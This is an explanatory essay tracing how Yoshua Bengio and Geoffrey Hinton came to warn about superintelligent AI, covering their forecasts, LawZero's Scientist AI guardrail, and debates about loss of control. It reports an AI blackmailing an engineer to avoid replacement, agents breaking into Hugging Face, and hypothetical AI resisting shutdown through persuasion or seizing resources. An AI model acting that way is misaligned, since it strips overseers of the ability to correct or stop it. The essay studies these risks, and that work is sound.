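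When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures. He found that it sometimes produced incoherent text, which suggested that it was still far from system 2. Within a month or two, though, he was increasingly impressed. The best systems had mostly mastered language, and he thought they were essentially passing the Turing test, in which a machine must converse in writing well enough to pass for a human. He had not expected this. In a podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he said the milestone alarmed him because Turing had considered human-level command of language the threshold to machines that could overtake us.

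GPT-4 followed in March 2023, and Bengio saw clear progress in its reasoning. He thought OpenAI had probably kept the basic design and used more computing power, longer training, and more or better data. This raised doubts about his argument, made in several papers, that neural networks lacked certain ingredients for system 2. If larger models could reason without those ingredients, human-level AI was closer than he had thought. If the ingredients were necessary, he had already spent more than two years on a new way of training large networks that might supply them, so the gap could close fairly soon in either case.

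He therefore cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years (2028 to 2043), with 90 per cent confidence. Bengio gives no calculation for these figures. Part of his evidence was the promise of his own unfinished research, which outsiders could not check and which a researcher can easily overrate. On the other hand, he did not want to find that his life's work was dangerous. He also accepted Hinton's argument that computers with human-level learning would soon surpass people because they can share what they learn much faster.

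Bengio worried about misuse before he worried about control. Language models had absorbed a great deal about people and society that somebody might one day exploit. With a little extra training, a malicious person could cheaply turn a harmless model into a harmful one. AutoGPT, a program that turned a chat model into an agent pursuing goals on the internet, showed that this too was cheap to do. By then he had decided to sign an open letter calling for more caution with systems more powerful than GPT-4. He began reading more about AI safety, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable and that researchers, himself included, were racing to build such agents anyway.

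Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), which he wrote that spring, sets out the argument in numbered steps. He begins with two hypotheses:

1. Human-level intelligence is possible in a machine, because brains are biological machines.
2. A computer with human-level learning abilities would generally surpass people, because of its technological advantages.

Engineers already know how to train systems that pursue goals, so Bengio infers that they could build a superintelligent one. Unless its goals strictly include the well-being of humanity, it could behave in catastrophically harmful ways. In his example, which is close to the one Ng discussed later, an AI told to fix climate change might design a virus that kills much of the human population. Bengio grants that future engineers may learn to align AI with human values well enough, but he says that they have not done so yet, and that a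 slight error in the goals could matter a great deal in a system much more powerful than people.

Most of this is Bostrom's argument, including the instrumental goals, but Bengio gives more weight to people who would cause a disaster on purpose. He argues that once the method for building a superintelligent agent is public, one person with genocidal intentions and enough technical skill could build one and tell it what to do. This argument does not depend on well-meaning engineers failing. Bengio's conclusions are about what could happen, and he does not estimate how likely it is.

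On 31 May 2023 the BBC reported in a headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. He writes that he never said this to the BBC or anyone else. He had told its reporter that the situation was "challenging, emotionally speaking, for people who are inside", especially those who had built a career and an identity around doing something useful for humanity. He meant that he was changing his mind about whether his own work fitted his values. Despite his correction, the host of the podcast in 2026 began by saying she had heard he was lost. He does describe strong feelings in the essay. His 20-month-old grandchild was "very present" in his thoughts, and some days he wished he could brush the horrible possibilities aside.

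### "One plus one equals two"

Bengio gave a shorter explanation to the journalist Garrison Lovely in autumn 2023, in Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*. He said that ten years earlier, or maybe even five, he might have dismissed the danger of machines smarter than people by saying "we'll just build them so that they will do what we want". Then he read Russell's book and began to realize that the problem was not so easy. When he later changed his estimate of when such machines would arrive, he said, the conclusion was like "one plus one equals two", because nobody knows how to make such an AI safe and it may come in five years.

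Neither belief is very alarming on its own. Someone who thinks superintelligence will be hard to control but is a century away can leave the problem to later generations, which is roughly what Bengio did between 2019 and 2022. Someone who thinks it is close but easy to control can look forward to it. Holding both beliefs gives a person reason to act at once, which would explain why an argument Bengio accepted in 2019 affected his work so little for three years, and why ChatGPT then affected it so much.

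That account is a little neater than the one in his essay, where he reaches his firm conclusion about control in 2023, from further reading, after the new models had already shortened his timeline. He might have come to the same view that year without having read Russell, though perhaps more slowly. Both accounts also date from 2023, after he had changed his mind, and they differ slightly on his old forecast. He gave it as "decades to centuries" in the essay, but agreed with Lovely that it had been 20 to 100 years.

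He told Lovely that he had since found another problem. Even if researchers learned to make AI safe, some people would use the same methods unsafely, and a small minority want machines that are smarter than humans and independent of them. Lovely mentioned reports that the Google co-founder Larry Page considers it speciesist to oppose superintelligent AI, and Bengio said that Richard Sutton had argued similarly. The idea gave Bengio "the creeps", and he thought that working towards machines that could overpower people and were designed to serve their own interests should be a crime, like human cloning.

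### David Krueger and the comment of 2016

Bengio had heard the arguments long before he read Russell. David Krueger learned about deep learning from Hinton's online lectures in 2012, realised that it might lead to superintelligence within a few decades, and went to Montreal to study under Bengio. Krueger later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he was already worried about human extinction and hoped the experts had good reasons not to be, but found that "nobody was really thinking about it". He said that the subject was taboo for most of his time in the field and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it, but he raised it every chance he got.

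Bengio supervised Krueger's master's degree, and his colleague Aaron Courville supervised the doctorate. Bengio told Lovely that he "didn't really pay too much attention" to Krueger's concerns, because the danger seemed so far away and the benefits would come first. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong remembers a similar reaction from 2014, when he was a master's student and asked Bengio about the danger at a conference in Montreal. Bengio jokingly asked whether he was a journalist, then said something hedged about current AI being very far from such concerns. The commenter describes part of this memory as vague, but it is consistent with Bengio's own account.

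One online exchange suggests an earlier change of mind. On 30 January 2016, the day after Knight's interview appeared, V_V (2016) posted extracts from it on LessWrong under the title *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, and concluded that Bengio had joined Ng and LeCun in publicly doubting that AI would soon threaten humanity with extinction. Another user, whom the forum now identifies as Krueger, replied that he was a doctoral student in Bengio's lab and had discussed the issue with him several times. He wrote of Bengio that "he has moved on this issue, as have Yann and Andrew".

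Krueger knew Bengio well enough to notice a shift. But he said the same of LeCun and Ng, who never came to share his fears, so he can hardly have meant by "moved" what "reversal" means here. He was comparing Knight's interview with the Popular Science article of a year earlier, which contrasted researchers' views with those of Musk and Gates. By that standard, it was progress for a famous researcher to say that people ought to be talking about the consequences of AI. Two years later, Bengio told Ford that he was not concerned, in an interview he could revise before publication. His own later statement is better evidence of his views than a student's earlier summary, and the two are compatible if by 2016 he had only become more willing to have others study the question.

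Krueger's influence is easier to see after 2022. A commenter on LessWrong wrote in 2023 that he "gets a lot of credit for Bengio taking AI risk seriously", and Bengio thanks him in the August essay. Krueger also says that he initiated the statement on extinction. But by then he had been making his case for about ten years to Bengio, his supervisor, who listened politely and kept to his research. Krueger probably made Bengio familiar with the arguments, so that Bengio knew where to look when the new models made him doubt his forecast.

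### Why researchers resist the conclusion

Bengio thinks he had another reason for not listening. He writes in the essay that most people want to see themselves as good and their work as useful. It is painful to think that one may have contributed to something greatly destructive, so people tend to dismiss the thought or look for reassuring arguments. In an interview published in May 2026 by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he said he had been "hiding behind the belief" that the danger was far in the future. He said he had wanted to feel good about his work on making AI smarter, and that money was not a motive.

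The host, Rob Wiblin, recalled that Bengio had called fears about loss of control "ridiculous" in *The New York Times* in 2019. Bengio thought he had used the word only about the *Terminator* films, with their time travel, but agreed that he had been saying dismissive things in those years.

Bengio also thinks emotion helps explain why he changed his mind. Buddhists say that reason alone is usually too weak to overcome an emotion that pushes a person the wrong way, and that it takes another emotion to do so. For him, that emotion was love for his children. After ChatGPT, he could no longer hide from himself the possibility that AI was heading for something terrible, and he could not have lived with doing nothing. He admitted that he did not know why this works for some people and not for others.

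The explanation accounts for the three years in which he accepted Russell's argument and changed almost nothing. It does not explain the timing very well, because he had loved his children just as much in 2019, and what was new in the winter of 2022–23 was the models. So the emotion seems to explain why he acted on his new belief more than why he came to hold it.

Wiblin objected more generally that each side can explain away the other's views psychologically. Worried researchers can say that people who disagree want to feel good about their work, and those people can reply that the researchers have read too much science fiction or need to believe that their safety work is important. Wiblin finds this kind of explanation frustrating and unconvincing when people apply it to him, and he does not expect it to persuade the other side either. He had also noticed that many people with no financial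 stake in AI see no serious danger.

*Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026) is an interview with one of the most senior researchers in machine learning, who calls superintelligence a science-fiction term. Jordan thinks the young people who resign from AI companies over the risk know that they will attract attention, and that resigning lets them feel virtuous and look important. Like Bengio, he points to people's motives, which can't show whether those people are right.

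Bengio accepted the objection. He told Wiblin that people who favour caution have to address the opposing arguments one by one, although he does not find this very effective. He had done this himself, talking to researchers who expected things to be fine and hoping for a while that somebody could reassure him. Their arguments did not convince him, but he said that he and Wiblin might still be wrong and that he hoped they were. In the essay he writes that his own thinking probably remains biased and that neither side should express certainty.

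Bengio's position is more modest than the talk of denial suggests. He compares it to a disagreement in 1939 between the physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi. Fermi thought there was perhaps a 10 per cent chance that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, and that the conservative thing was to play the possibility down. Szilard thought the conservative thing was to assume it would happen and take precautions. Bengio thinks his colleagues often apply Fermi's caution, which suits a scientist deciding what to claim, to questions about what to do, which need Szilard's. A sceptic can accept this distinction and still object that the chance is far below 10 per cent, or that the precautions are too burdensome.

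Wiblin also reminded Bengio that in 2023 he had put the chance of disaster at 20 per cent. Bengio now prefers not to give a number, because nobody has the data to calculate one and a figure sounds like a commitment. In October 2025, according to Fortune, he said that even a 1 per cent chance of extinction, or of losing democracy, would be unacceptable. Unlike Ng, who tried to show that the probability is tiny, Bengio argues that anyone who cannot show this should take precautions.

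### LawZero and the "Scientist AI"

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal (Booth, 2025, *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, *Time*). It started with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* Its backers include the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico. LawZero aims to build what Bengio calls a Scientist AI, a system designed to understand the world without having goals of its own in it.

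Bengio told 80,000 Hours that current models pick up unwanted goals in two ways. Developers first train a model to imitate human writing, and since people want to survive, the model may learn to act as if it does too. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers and actions that people approve of or that complete a task. A model that gets good at completing tasks may infer that it must keep running to complete them, as Bostrom predicted. In one simulated test, Anthropic's Claude tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid replacement. Bengio does not know which kind of training causes such behaviour and worries about both.

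LawZero would use much the same data and neural networks as other developers but train the model for a different task. Instead of learning which words are likely to come next, as an ordinary language model does, a Scientist AI would learn how likely a statement is to be true, given other statements. To allow this, LawZero's researchers would label almost every sentence in the training data as something that somebody said. They would label only a small number, such as proved theorems and scientific measurements, as facts. The model would have to find the facts that best explain all the training data, including why people said what they said.

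Bengio gives the example of people who claim that the Earth is flat. A model that imitates people can repeat the claim if enough people make it. A Scientist AI would have to explain why they make it, which includes estimating the probability that the Earth is flat. Given the rest of its training data, the best explanation is that these people share a false belief.

Bayes's rule describes what the model should ideally compute:

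P(explanation | data) ∝ P(data | explanation) × P(explanation)

The left side is how likely an explanation is given the data. It is proportional to how well the explanation predicts the data, multiplied by how plausible the explanation was beforehand, and simpler explanations start out as more plausible. Bengio says his training objective is best satisfied when the model follows this rule. Such a model has no incentive to please or deceive anyone. Like a weather forecast, it would predict outcomes without preferring any of them.

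Its first use would be as a guardrail. An ordinary AI agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and the system blocks the action if the estimate is too high. Real networks always make some errors, and a clever agent might find the cases in which the guardrail is wrong. Bengio proposes that the model also estimate how reliable its answer is, and reject the question when the answer is too unreliable. By July 2026 LawZero had a formal safety case for this non-agentic version, according to Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026).

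But customers want agents, and Bengio now thinks he can build a safe one from the same model. A program would use the model to estimate how likely each action is to achieve the user's goal without breaking a safety rule, then choose the best one. The same model would do both the planning and the checking, so no separate agent would be looking for weaknesses in the guardrail. The theory behind this is newer, and he had said little about it in public before 2026.

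Two readers of 80,000 Hours' summary, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), had doubts. One, who posts as Linch, compared an army whose AI advises soldiers where to aim with an army whose AI does the shooting, and the second seems likely to win. Linch did not see how an agent based on prediction could match one that had learned by acting. The other, Michael Dickens, thought that even a perfectly honest AI would not save a reckless world. A few careful people would ask it whether their plan for superintelligence was safe, but many others would ask only how to build one, and still others would accept a high risk to get there before the reckless ones did. Bengio agrees that the technology would not be enough without international agreements. Linch's objection is more serious for Bengio's design, and LawZero would have to build a working system to answer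 it.

### More hope for a solution and more alarm about the race

Goldman (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, reported in January that Bengio's optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year. In 2023 he had felt "desperate" and had no idea how anyone could fix the problem, but he was now "very confident" that people could build AI without hidden goals. He told 80,000 Hours that the main reason was about eight months of mathematical work, which had turned his intuitions into precise conditions under which an AI would almost never do harm of its own accord.

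This confidence deserves some of the suspicion Bengio recommends, since he says researchers tend to think well of whatever they are working on, and he grew hopeful about a project he leads. He has also said that deciding to do something about the risk saved him from his anxiety. He told Goldman that his optimism is uncommon among people who work on catastrophic risks. But that optimism rests on mathematics that others can check, unlike his forecasts.

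The guarantees cover only what an AI might do by itself. When he recorded the 80,000 Hours interview in April 2026, Bengio thought a small group using AI to set up a worldwide dictatorship was probably a more likely catastrophe than loss of control, partly because he now saw a way to prevent loss of control. He has also stopped making the kind of forecast he made in 2023. In the podcast interview early in 2026, he called himself "fairly agnostic about timelines" and said people should stop waiting for a single moment when AI reaches human level. He would rather track particular skills, above all AI research, because an AI as good as the best researchers could speed up progress in everything else.

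Meanwhile, evidence of AI misbehaviour was growing. Bengio told Transformer, in an interview about the second International AI Safety Report, which he chairs, that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). After the break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents that summer, he published a blog post on 11 September titled *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* He sees the break-in as part of a longer history of misalignment, in which AI systems behave in ways their makers did not intend, whereas Ng treated it as a fault for engineers to repair.

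A few days later he told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed guardrails like those on nuclear arms, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). By then Canada and Germany had promised LawZero 300 million Canadian dollars. In late November he said, "We're racing towards huge dangers," which CBS News used as its headline.

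On 8 October 2026, Bengio addressed an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. He writes that he has "never been more confident" that there is a path to AI that stays under human control. But he also writes that no company or country is prepared to build AI safely, and that he does not expect governments to regulate it in time. A week earlier he had briefed the UN Security Council, where Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, gave similar speeches, but he thinks they have not acted on what they said.

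The letter also contains his harshest account of his own past. He writes that he had fallen into "motivated reasoning" and believed what he needed to believe to keep doing the work he loved. He had told himself that the risks, if real, were remote, and that others would find the solutions in time. He now wonders whether the world would be better off if he and his colleagues had listened to the people who warned them much earlier. He grants that researchers inside the companies have information and resources that outsiders lack, but he asks those who put safety first to leave. LawZero had a plan to raise billions more but lacked time and people like them.

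## Geoffrey Hinton: a changed view of when and how machines surpass people

Bengio took part of his 2023 argument from Geoffrey Hinton, who had only just come to believe it. For about fifty years Hinton had assumed that brains learn better than computers, and that neural networks would improve by becoming more like brains. Early in 2023 he decided that this was wrong and that machines would overtake people much sooner than he had thought. He had already doubted in 2015 that people could control such machines, so his opinion on that changed much less.

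### "No sooner than 2070"

In 2015 Hinton gave the keynote at a meeting of AI researchers at the Royal Society in London, where Bostrom also spoke. As the meeting wound down, Khatchadourian found the two men talking. Hinton said he did not expect AI for decades, "no sooner than 2070", and added, "I am in the camp that is hopeless." He seems to have been echoing a remark Bostrom had made earlier that day. A man in the audience had objected that people could not even control computer worms, so they could hardly hope to contain an AI. Bostrom replied that people tended to fall into two camps, those who thought the problem hopeless and those who thought it would solve itself, and that either belief implied no need for effort now.

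Bostrom asked whether Hinton meant that AI would not be a cause for good. Hinton said he thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. Bostrom then asked why he was doing the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

Khatchadourian asked Hinton whether people could control an AI. Hinton compared this to asking whether a child can control his parents. He said a baby can control its mother because of "biological hardwiring", but otherwise less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. This is close to Bostrom's position, except on when machines will surpass people. Bostrom liked to make the same point with gorillas, which are close to extinction in a world run by humans, who are more intelligent.

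When Ford interviewed him three years later, Hinton objected to the usual picture of human-level AI as a single all-purpose machine, like the android in *Star Trek*. He expected networks to become much better than people at some things, such as interpreting medical images, while staying much worse at others. He thought reasoning would come late. Ford asked when a machine might pass a two-hour Turing test instead of a five-minute one. Hinton saw a reasonable probability of it happening in 10 to 100 years, and a very small probability of it happening before the end of the next decade.

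He also thought there was a big probability that something else would wipe out humanity within the century. His examples were nuclear war and a disgruntled graduate student making a virus that is very contagious, very lethal and slow to cause symptoms. He called these threats "much bigger than AI" and said people should worry about them, "not ultra-intelligent systems".

That last remark counts as a dismissal, since Hinton was telling people not to worry about superintelligence yet. But the word fits him less well than it fits Ng, or Bengio in the same year. He ranked AI below two other existential threats but did not call it science fiction. He said that human-level AI was far off and that other dangers mattered more, which are two of the four claims a dismissal can contain. He never said that AI would be easy to control, and his joke about the hopeless camp suggests he thought people could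 do little about it. Someone with these views can ignore the problem while human-level AI seems far off, but has no other reason for reassurance if it starts to seem close.

### What he already knew in 2018

Hinton described half of his later argument to Ford without drawing an alarming conclusion from it. He explained that neural networks differ from older AI programs, which kept their knowledge as a list of facts that one program could copy to another. A network's knowledge is in the strengths of its connections. "There's no way that you can give me your connection strengths," he said, and they would be no use to him because no two brains have the same wiring. People therefore have to teach by example. A pupil sees how the teacher responds to a situation and gradually changes until he would respond the same way.

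He also told Ford that very advanced AI would have to consist of communities of systems, since a community can take in much more data than any one member. He expected its members to learn from each other as people do, by passing on training examples. He had not yet connected the community's advantage in data with how its members share what they learn. Copies of a digital network can exchange connection strengths, which brains cannot do.

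### Mortal computing

Hinton made the connection while trying to save electricity. Rothman (2023) reported in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* that Hinton worked on hardware that more closely resembled the brain in his last few years at Google. An ordinary computer stores a network's weights as numbers. Hinton wanted to build the weights into the chip by varying how well each connection conducts electricity. He thought such a system could run on 30 watts instead of a megawatt.

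The drawback is that nobody could copy the weights, so each machine would have to learn for itself ("they would have to go to school," Hinton said). When someone took a machine apart, its knowledge would disappear. He called this "mortal computing".

Such a machine also needs a different way to learn. The standard method, backpropagation, traces errors back through the network, which requires an exact description of what every unit does. That description is unavailable when every chip behaves slightly differently. In a December 2022 paper, Hinton proposed an alternative, the forward-forward algorithm, which has no backward pass. The network receives real data and then false data, and each layer adjusts its own weights to respond strongly to the real data and weakly to the false.

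*Rage Against the Machine*, a December 2023 profile in Toronto Life, reports that as Hinton's systems became more like brains, they used less power but performed worse. They also passed on knowledge slowly, as a human teacher does. Hinton had hoped to catch up with the brain, but he began to see that ordinary digital systems had advantages no brain could have.

### How copies share what they learn

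Hinton explained the advantage most clearly at a conference in May 2024, in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024). Training on many machines at once works like this:

1. Engineers put the same weights on every machine, so that all the copies are identical.
2. Each copy works through a different part of the data and calculates how every weight should change to reduce its errors. This list of changes comes from a quantity called the gradient.
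3. The machines combine the gradients, and every copy makes the same combined change.
4. The copies are still identical, and each has learned from everything that all of them saw. The cycle then starts again.

In symbols, with *N* copies:

new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

Here g₁ is the gradient from the first copy, g₂ the gradient from the second, and so on, and η is a small number that sets the step size. Hinton told Rothman that ten thousand networks could learn ten thousand different things at once and then share them. He thinks this is why GPT-4 could know so much more than any person, since many copies had between them looked at the whole internet.

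The method depends on digital computers carrying out the same instructions identically. Because they do, engineers can also store a network's weights and run them on another machine, so the network can outlive its hardware. In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown quotes Hinton's summary from a talk in May 2023: "So we've got immortality, but it's not for us."

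### 160 seconds or 13,000 years

A rough calculation shows how large the difference is. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and stores each as a 16-bit number:

10¹² × 16 = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits

A link that carries 100 gigabits a second can send all of this in 160 seconds. Linguists have estimated that people convey about 39 bits a second when they talk, in fast and slow languages alike. At that rate, the same number of bits would take about 13,000 years of nonstop talking.

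The ratio is about 2.6 billion to one, but it exaggerates the machines' advantage. People do not need to send each other everything they know, because a listener already shares most of the speaker's background. A short warning that a bridge has collapsed can change many plans. One author can also teach millions of readers, some of them centuries later. And the number of bits in a model is a poor measure of its knowledge, since engineers can often store the weights at a quarter of the precision and lose little.

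The copies must exchange gradients after every step of training, many thousands of times, so developers pack the machines together and join them with very fast links. Only copies of the same model can share in this way. A model with a different design has to learn from another model's answers. Hinton helped to develop a good method for this, called distillation, in which one model learns from the probabilities another gives to several possible answers. He compared it to an art teacher who says that a painting is a Titian but has aspects that are quite like a Raphael, which is more helpful than the name alone. Distillation is still far slower than copying weights.

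In one respect, the calculation overstates how well people can share knowledge. A brain has about a hundred trillion connections, and a listener who heard every one described still could not reproduce them in their own brain.

The advantage is very large, but it lies in pooling experience. Hinton's favourite illustration is a doctor who has seen a hundred million patients. That doctor would recognise diseases that others have never met, but would not necessarily be better at planning or at outwitting anyone. To argue from shared experience to a machine that surpasses people at nearly everything, Hinton also needs evidence that networks can reason, and in early 2023 he thought he had some.

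### Jokes, GPT-4 and Roger Grosse

Hinton likes to answer emails with a single rude sentence. When Fox News asked him for an interview, he settled on "Fox News is an oxy moron" and asked ChatGPT to explain the joke. According to Rothman, it replied that the sentence implied Fox News was fake news. Hinton was astonished when he pointed out the space before "moron" and it added that Fox News was addictive, like the drug OxyContin.

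ChatGPT could also solve the brain teasers he gave it. He told Toronto Life that this was "way more reasoning" than researchers had expected from such programs a few years earlier. He had considered reasoning the hardest ability and had told Ford it would come late, so this was evidence against his own forecast.

Hinton found another reason in a comparison between GPT-4 and the brain, which Hamilton (2023) reported in *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter*. The brain has some 100 trillion connections and the network behind ChatGPT has between 500 billion and a trillion, yet Hinton said GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any single person. He concluded that it might have a much better learning algorithm than the brain has. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because GPT-4 had also read far more than any person could. Its knowledge could come from a better algorithm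 or from more reading, and we can't tell which from the number of connections alone.

By then Hinton expected AI to become smarter than people in perhaps 5 to 20 years, the same range Bengio gave that summer. "I suddenly decided I was wrong," he told Toronto Life about his belief that the brain was superior. He explained the change consistently over the following year. In an October 2023 lecture at the University of Toronto, he cited the rapid advance of language models and the ability of digital systems to copy themselves and share information (Schwartz Reisman Institute, *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*, 2023).

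Hinton almost certainly already knew that copies of a digital model could share what they learned, since engineers, some of them at Google, had been training networks on many machines at once for about ten years. But his own attempt to build something more like the brain had now disappointed him, just as large digital models began to do things he had thought were decades away. Their performance made him see the need for an explanation, which the sharing between copies provided.

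Around March 2023, Hinton began talking to researchers who were already afraid, among them Roger Grosse, a colleague at the University of Toronto who also worked at Anthropic. Hinton told Digital Watch that he had become acutely aware of the existential threat at the beginning of the year, and that Grosse and the others then encouraged him to go public. On this account, the technical work had convinced him of the threat before Grosse persuaded him to speak about it. Bengio, by contrast, heard the arguments from Krueger for years before he was ready to believe them.

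Hinton does not credit a book for changing his mind in any of these accounts. He must have known Bostrom's argument, since the two had discussed the subject eight years earlier, and he explains the danger in much the same terms. But he already agreed with the part about control in 2015. He later changed his mind about learning algorithms and hardware, about which he had little to learn from Bostrom's book.

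Hinton also does not describe an emotional change like Bengio's. Months after he began warning that AI might end humanity, he told Toronto Life, "I haven't absorbed it emotionally." When Rothman visited him, he drew on his experience of losing two wives to cancer. He said that people's first reaction to AI, as to cancer, is to look for a way to cut it out, even when that is a fantasy. He thought the choice was then between denial and stoicism. This comparison may explain his calm manner and why he talks about making AI "not as awful for humanity as it might be", but he did not offer it as a reason for believing in the danger.

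### Why he left Google

Hinton announced at the start of May 2023 that he was leaving Google. A year later he told Digital Watch that he had several reasons, one being that he was 75 and had decided to retire at that age anyway. He did want to speak freely, but he said, "I didn't just leave in order to talk about the dangers of AI." This corrected the widespread story that he had resigned to warn the world, which Hamilton had repeated in writing that he quit "specifically to share his concerns". Brown had reported both Hinton's age and his change of mind the month he left.

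So his departure is weaker evidence of alarm than the headlines suggested, and no evidence that Google had alarmed him. He told the audience in May 2023 that he did not think the company had done anything wrong, and that competition made AI development inevitable. His willingness to be thought a crank is better evidence that his alarm was sincere. Aaron Brindle, who had handled his press at Google, warned him that the subject might overshadow his other achievements. Hinton answered that the best thing to do with a good reputation is to squander it, because "you can't take it with you when you're dead".

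Reports also differ on whether Hinton regrets his work. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, writes that Hinton said he regretted it when he left Google. But Rothman reported in November 2023 that Hinton did not regret it, and that he had sent one journalist a link to Edith Piaf's "Non, je ne regrette rien". Hinton told Rothman that nobody thought the technology would succeed when he began his research, and that even when it started succeeding, nobody expected it to happen so quickly.

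### From better learning to loss of control

The rest of Hinton's case relies on the instrumental goals that Bostrom had described, because learning better than people does not by itself make a machine dangerous. He argues that an effective system must be able to set its own subgoals, and that gaining more control is a useful subgoal for almost any purpose. He gave Toronto Life the example of a general who tells soldiers to defeat the enemy and leaves them to work out the steps, including where to point their guns. He also said that some technology companies already let AI systems acquire new server space without asking anyone.

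When the profile's writer suggested simply switching the system off, Hinton replied that it would talk the person at the switch out of it. He compared the situation to a world run by two-year-olds, where an adult could take over by promising everybody free candy. His argument assumes a system that is much better than people at persuasion and that would try to stay on. Hinton thought it could learn manipulation from everything people have written, including Machiavelli's work, but in 2023 he had no example of a system that had done anything of the kind.

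David Duvenaud, another colleague at Toronto, described how people could lose control to machines that do not seek it. In his account, companies and armies that let machines make decisions will beat those that do not, so people will hand over one decision after another until they no longer influence how things run. If Hinton is right that digital systems learn better, this could happen even if he is wrong about subgoals.

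### Objections and replies

Nick Frosst was Hinton's first employee at Google's laboratory in Toronto and later co-founded Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses. He told Toronto Life that these models take in a sequence of words, do a lot of mathematics and put out another sequence. In his view, they predict the next word without thinking and "don't have the potential to go rogue".

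Hinton argues that a network has to understand a text to predict its next word really well. Critics often say that such a model only repeats fragments of what it has read. He called this as stupid as saying that people consist of bits of the animals they eat, since digestion breaks food down and the body makes something new from it. He also noted that a chatbot will sometimes say it misunderstood a question, and asked what it was doing the rest of the time if not understanding.

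The food comparison shows that a system made of borrowed parts can be something new, but it doesn't show that a language model is. How language models perform is better evidence, and so far it counts against Frosst. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on the kind of model he thought could not go rogue, though he was describing the models of 2023.

A second objection, which Ng had made in 2015, is that the networks need far more text than people do. Hinton answered that this describes a network before training. He said that once trained, GPT-4 could learn something new from very little, much as a physicist grasps a new experimental result faster than a schoolchild. This is only a partial answer, since the physicist needed far less reading than GPT-4 to reach that point. But Hinton's main argument can still hold, because a slow learner with ten thousand copies, each studying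 something different, may end up knowing more than a quick learner who works alone.

The objection is stronger for physical skills, because there is no collection of examples comparable to the internet. Hinton accepts that AI is worst at handling objects and recommends plumbing as a career, though he expects networks to learn faster once they can handle things for themselves. He told Digital Watch that he and LeCun disagreed mainly about how capable the systems already are. Hinton considers them intelligent, while LeCun thinks they are less intelligent than a cat.

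Some people accept that machines will surpass us but doubt that this would be the end of us. At the October 2023 lecture, the philosopher Jennifer Nagel suggested that advanced AI might find people interesting enough to take their side. She told Hinton that she didn't have to be smarter than him to be worth talking to, as long as she knew something he didn't. Elon Musk had told Hinton by phone that machines would keep people around out of curiosity, which Hinton thought "a pretty thin thread for existence to hang on". Even if Nagel is right, machines that find people interesting might still confine them, as people confine animals in zoos.

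Hinton had begun to say that researchers were creating "beings". In June 2026 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, attacked this language, replying that they were creating interactive fiction, trained to predict what actual beings would say. Hinton believes that chatbots can have subjective experience, and he argues for this with a thought experiment. A chatbot with a camera and a robot arm points at an object correctly. Someone then puts a prism in front of the lens, and the chatbot points to one side. When told about the prism, the chatbot says that the object is straight ahead but that it had the subjective experience of seeing it off to the side. Hinton thinks the chatbot would be using the phrase "subjective experience" exactly as people do, to describe how the world would have to be for its perception to be correct.

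Many philosophers would say that this explains how people use the words but not what the experience is like. Hinton's case for danger relies only on a system's ability to copy its weights, pursue subgoals and persuade someone not to switch it off, and a system that feels nothing can do all three. Hinton could therefore be wrong that AI systems are beings without much of the urgency disappearing, contrary to what Lichtenberg suggests.

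### "Maternal instincts"

In 2023 Hinton had no solution to offer. "My guess is that they will take over," he told the audience in Toronto, and he hoped he was wrong. He declined to sign the spring letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought China would not stop. But in October he joined Bengio and 22 others in asking companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

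In August 2025 he proposed that companies give AI "maternal instincts", so that it would want to care for people and protect them. He had told Khatchadourian in 2015 that a baby can control its mother, but he mentioned it only in passing, as an exception, while explaining why control would usually fail. By 2025 this exception had become his main hope, because it was the only case he knew in which the less intelligent party gets its way.

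The comparison shows how much human control Hinton has given up. A baby can make its mother come by crying, but it cannot correct her, replace her or decide what she wants for it. Bostrom and Russell were looking for machines that people could still correct, whereas Hinton's machines would use their own judgement in looking after people. If they were even slightly wrong about what is good for us, we could not correct them.

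It is also unclear how to build such a thing. Mothers' instincts evolved over millions of years. When asked in 2024 whether engineers could make a model compassionate by adjusting its weights, Hinton doubted it. He had once tried setting the weights of a small network by hand, using one mouse button to decrease a weight and another to increase it, and found it very difficult. In a large network, the effect of each unit depends on what all the others are doing. He thought developers could instead get an empathetic model by training it on data that shows empathy.

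Hinton was still recommending better training data at a conference in New York in May 2026, where he asked whether anyone would teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers. Developers can at least choose better data, but this may teach a model to write as a caring person would without making it care. The difference would show only when caring conflicted with some other goal.

At the same conference he gave a reason to doubt that companies would try. He said evolution had made people loyal to their own tribe and "extremely nasty" to others because tribes competed. Companies were now competing to make the smartest AI, and he did not expect that competition to produce kind AI either. He said someone who cared about the future of humanity would try many approaches in the hope of developing better beings, but someone with stock options would build a bigger computer.

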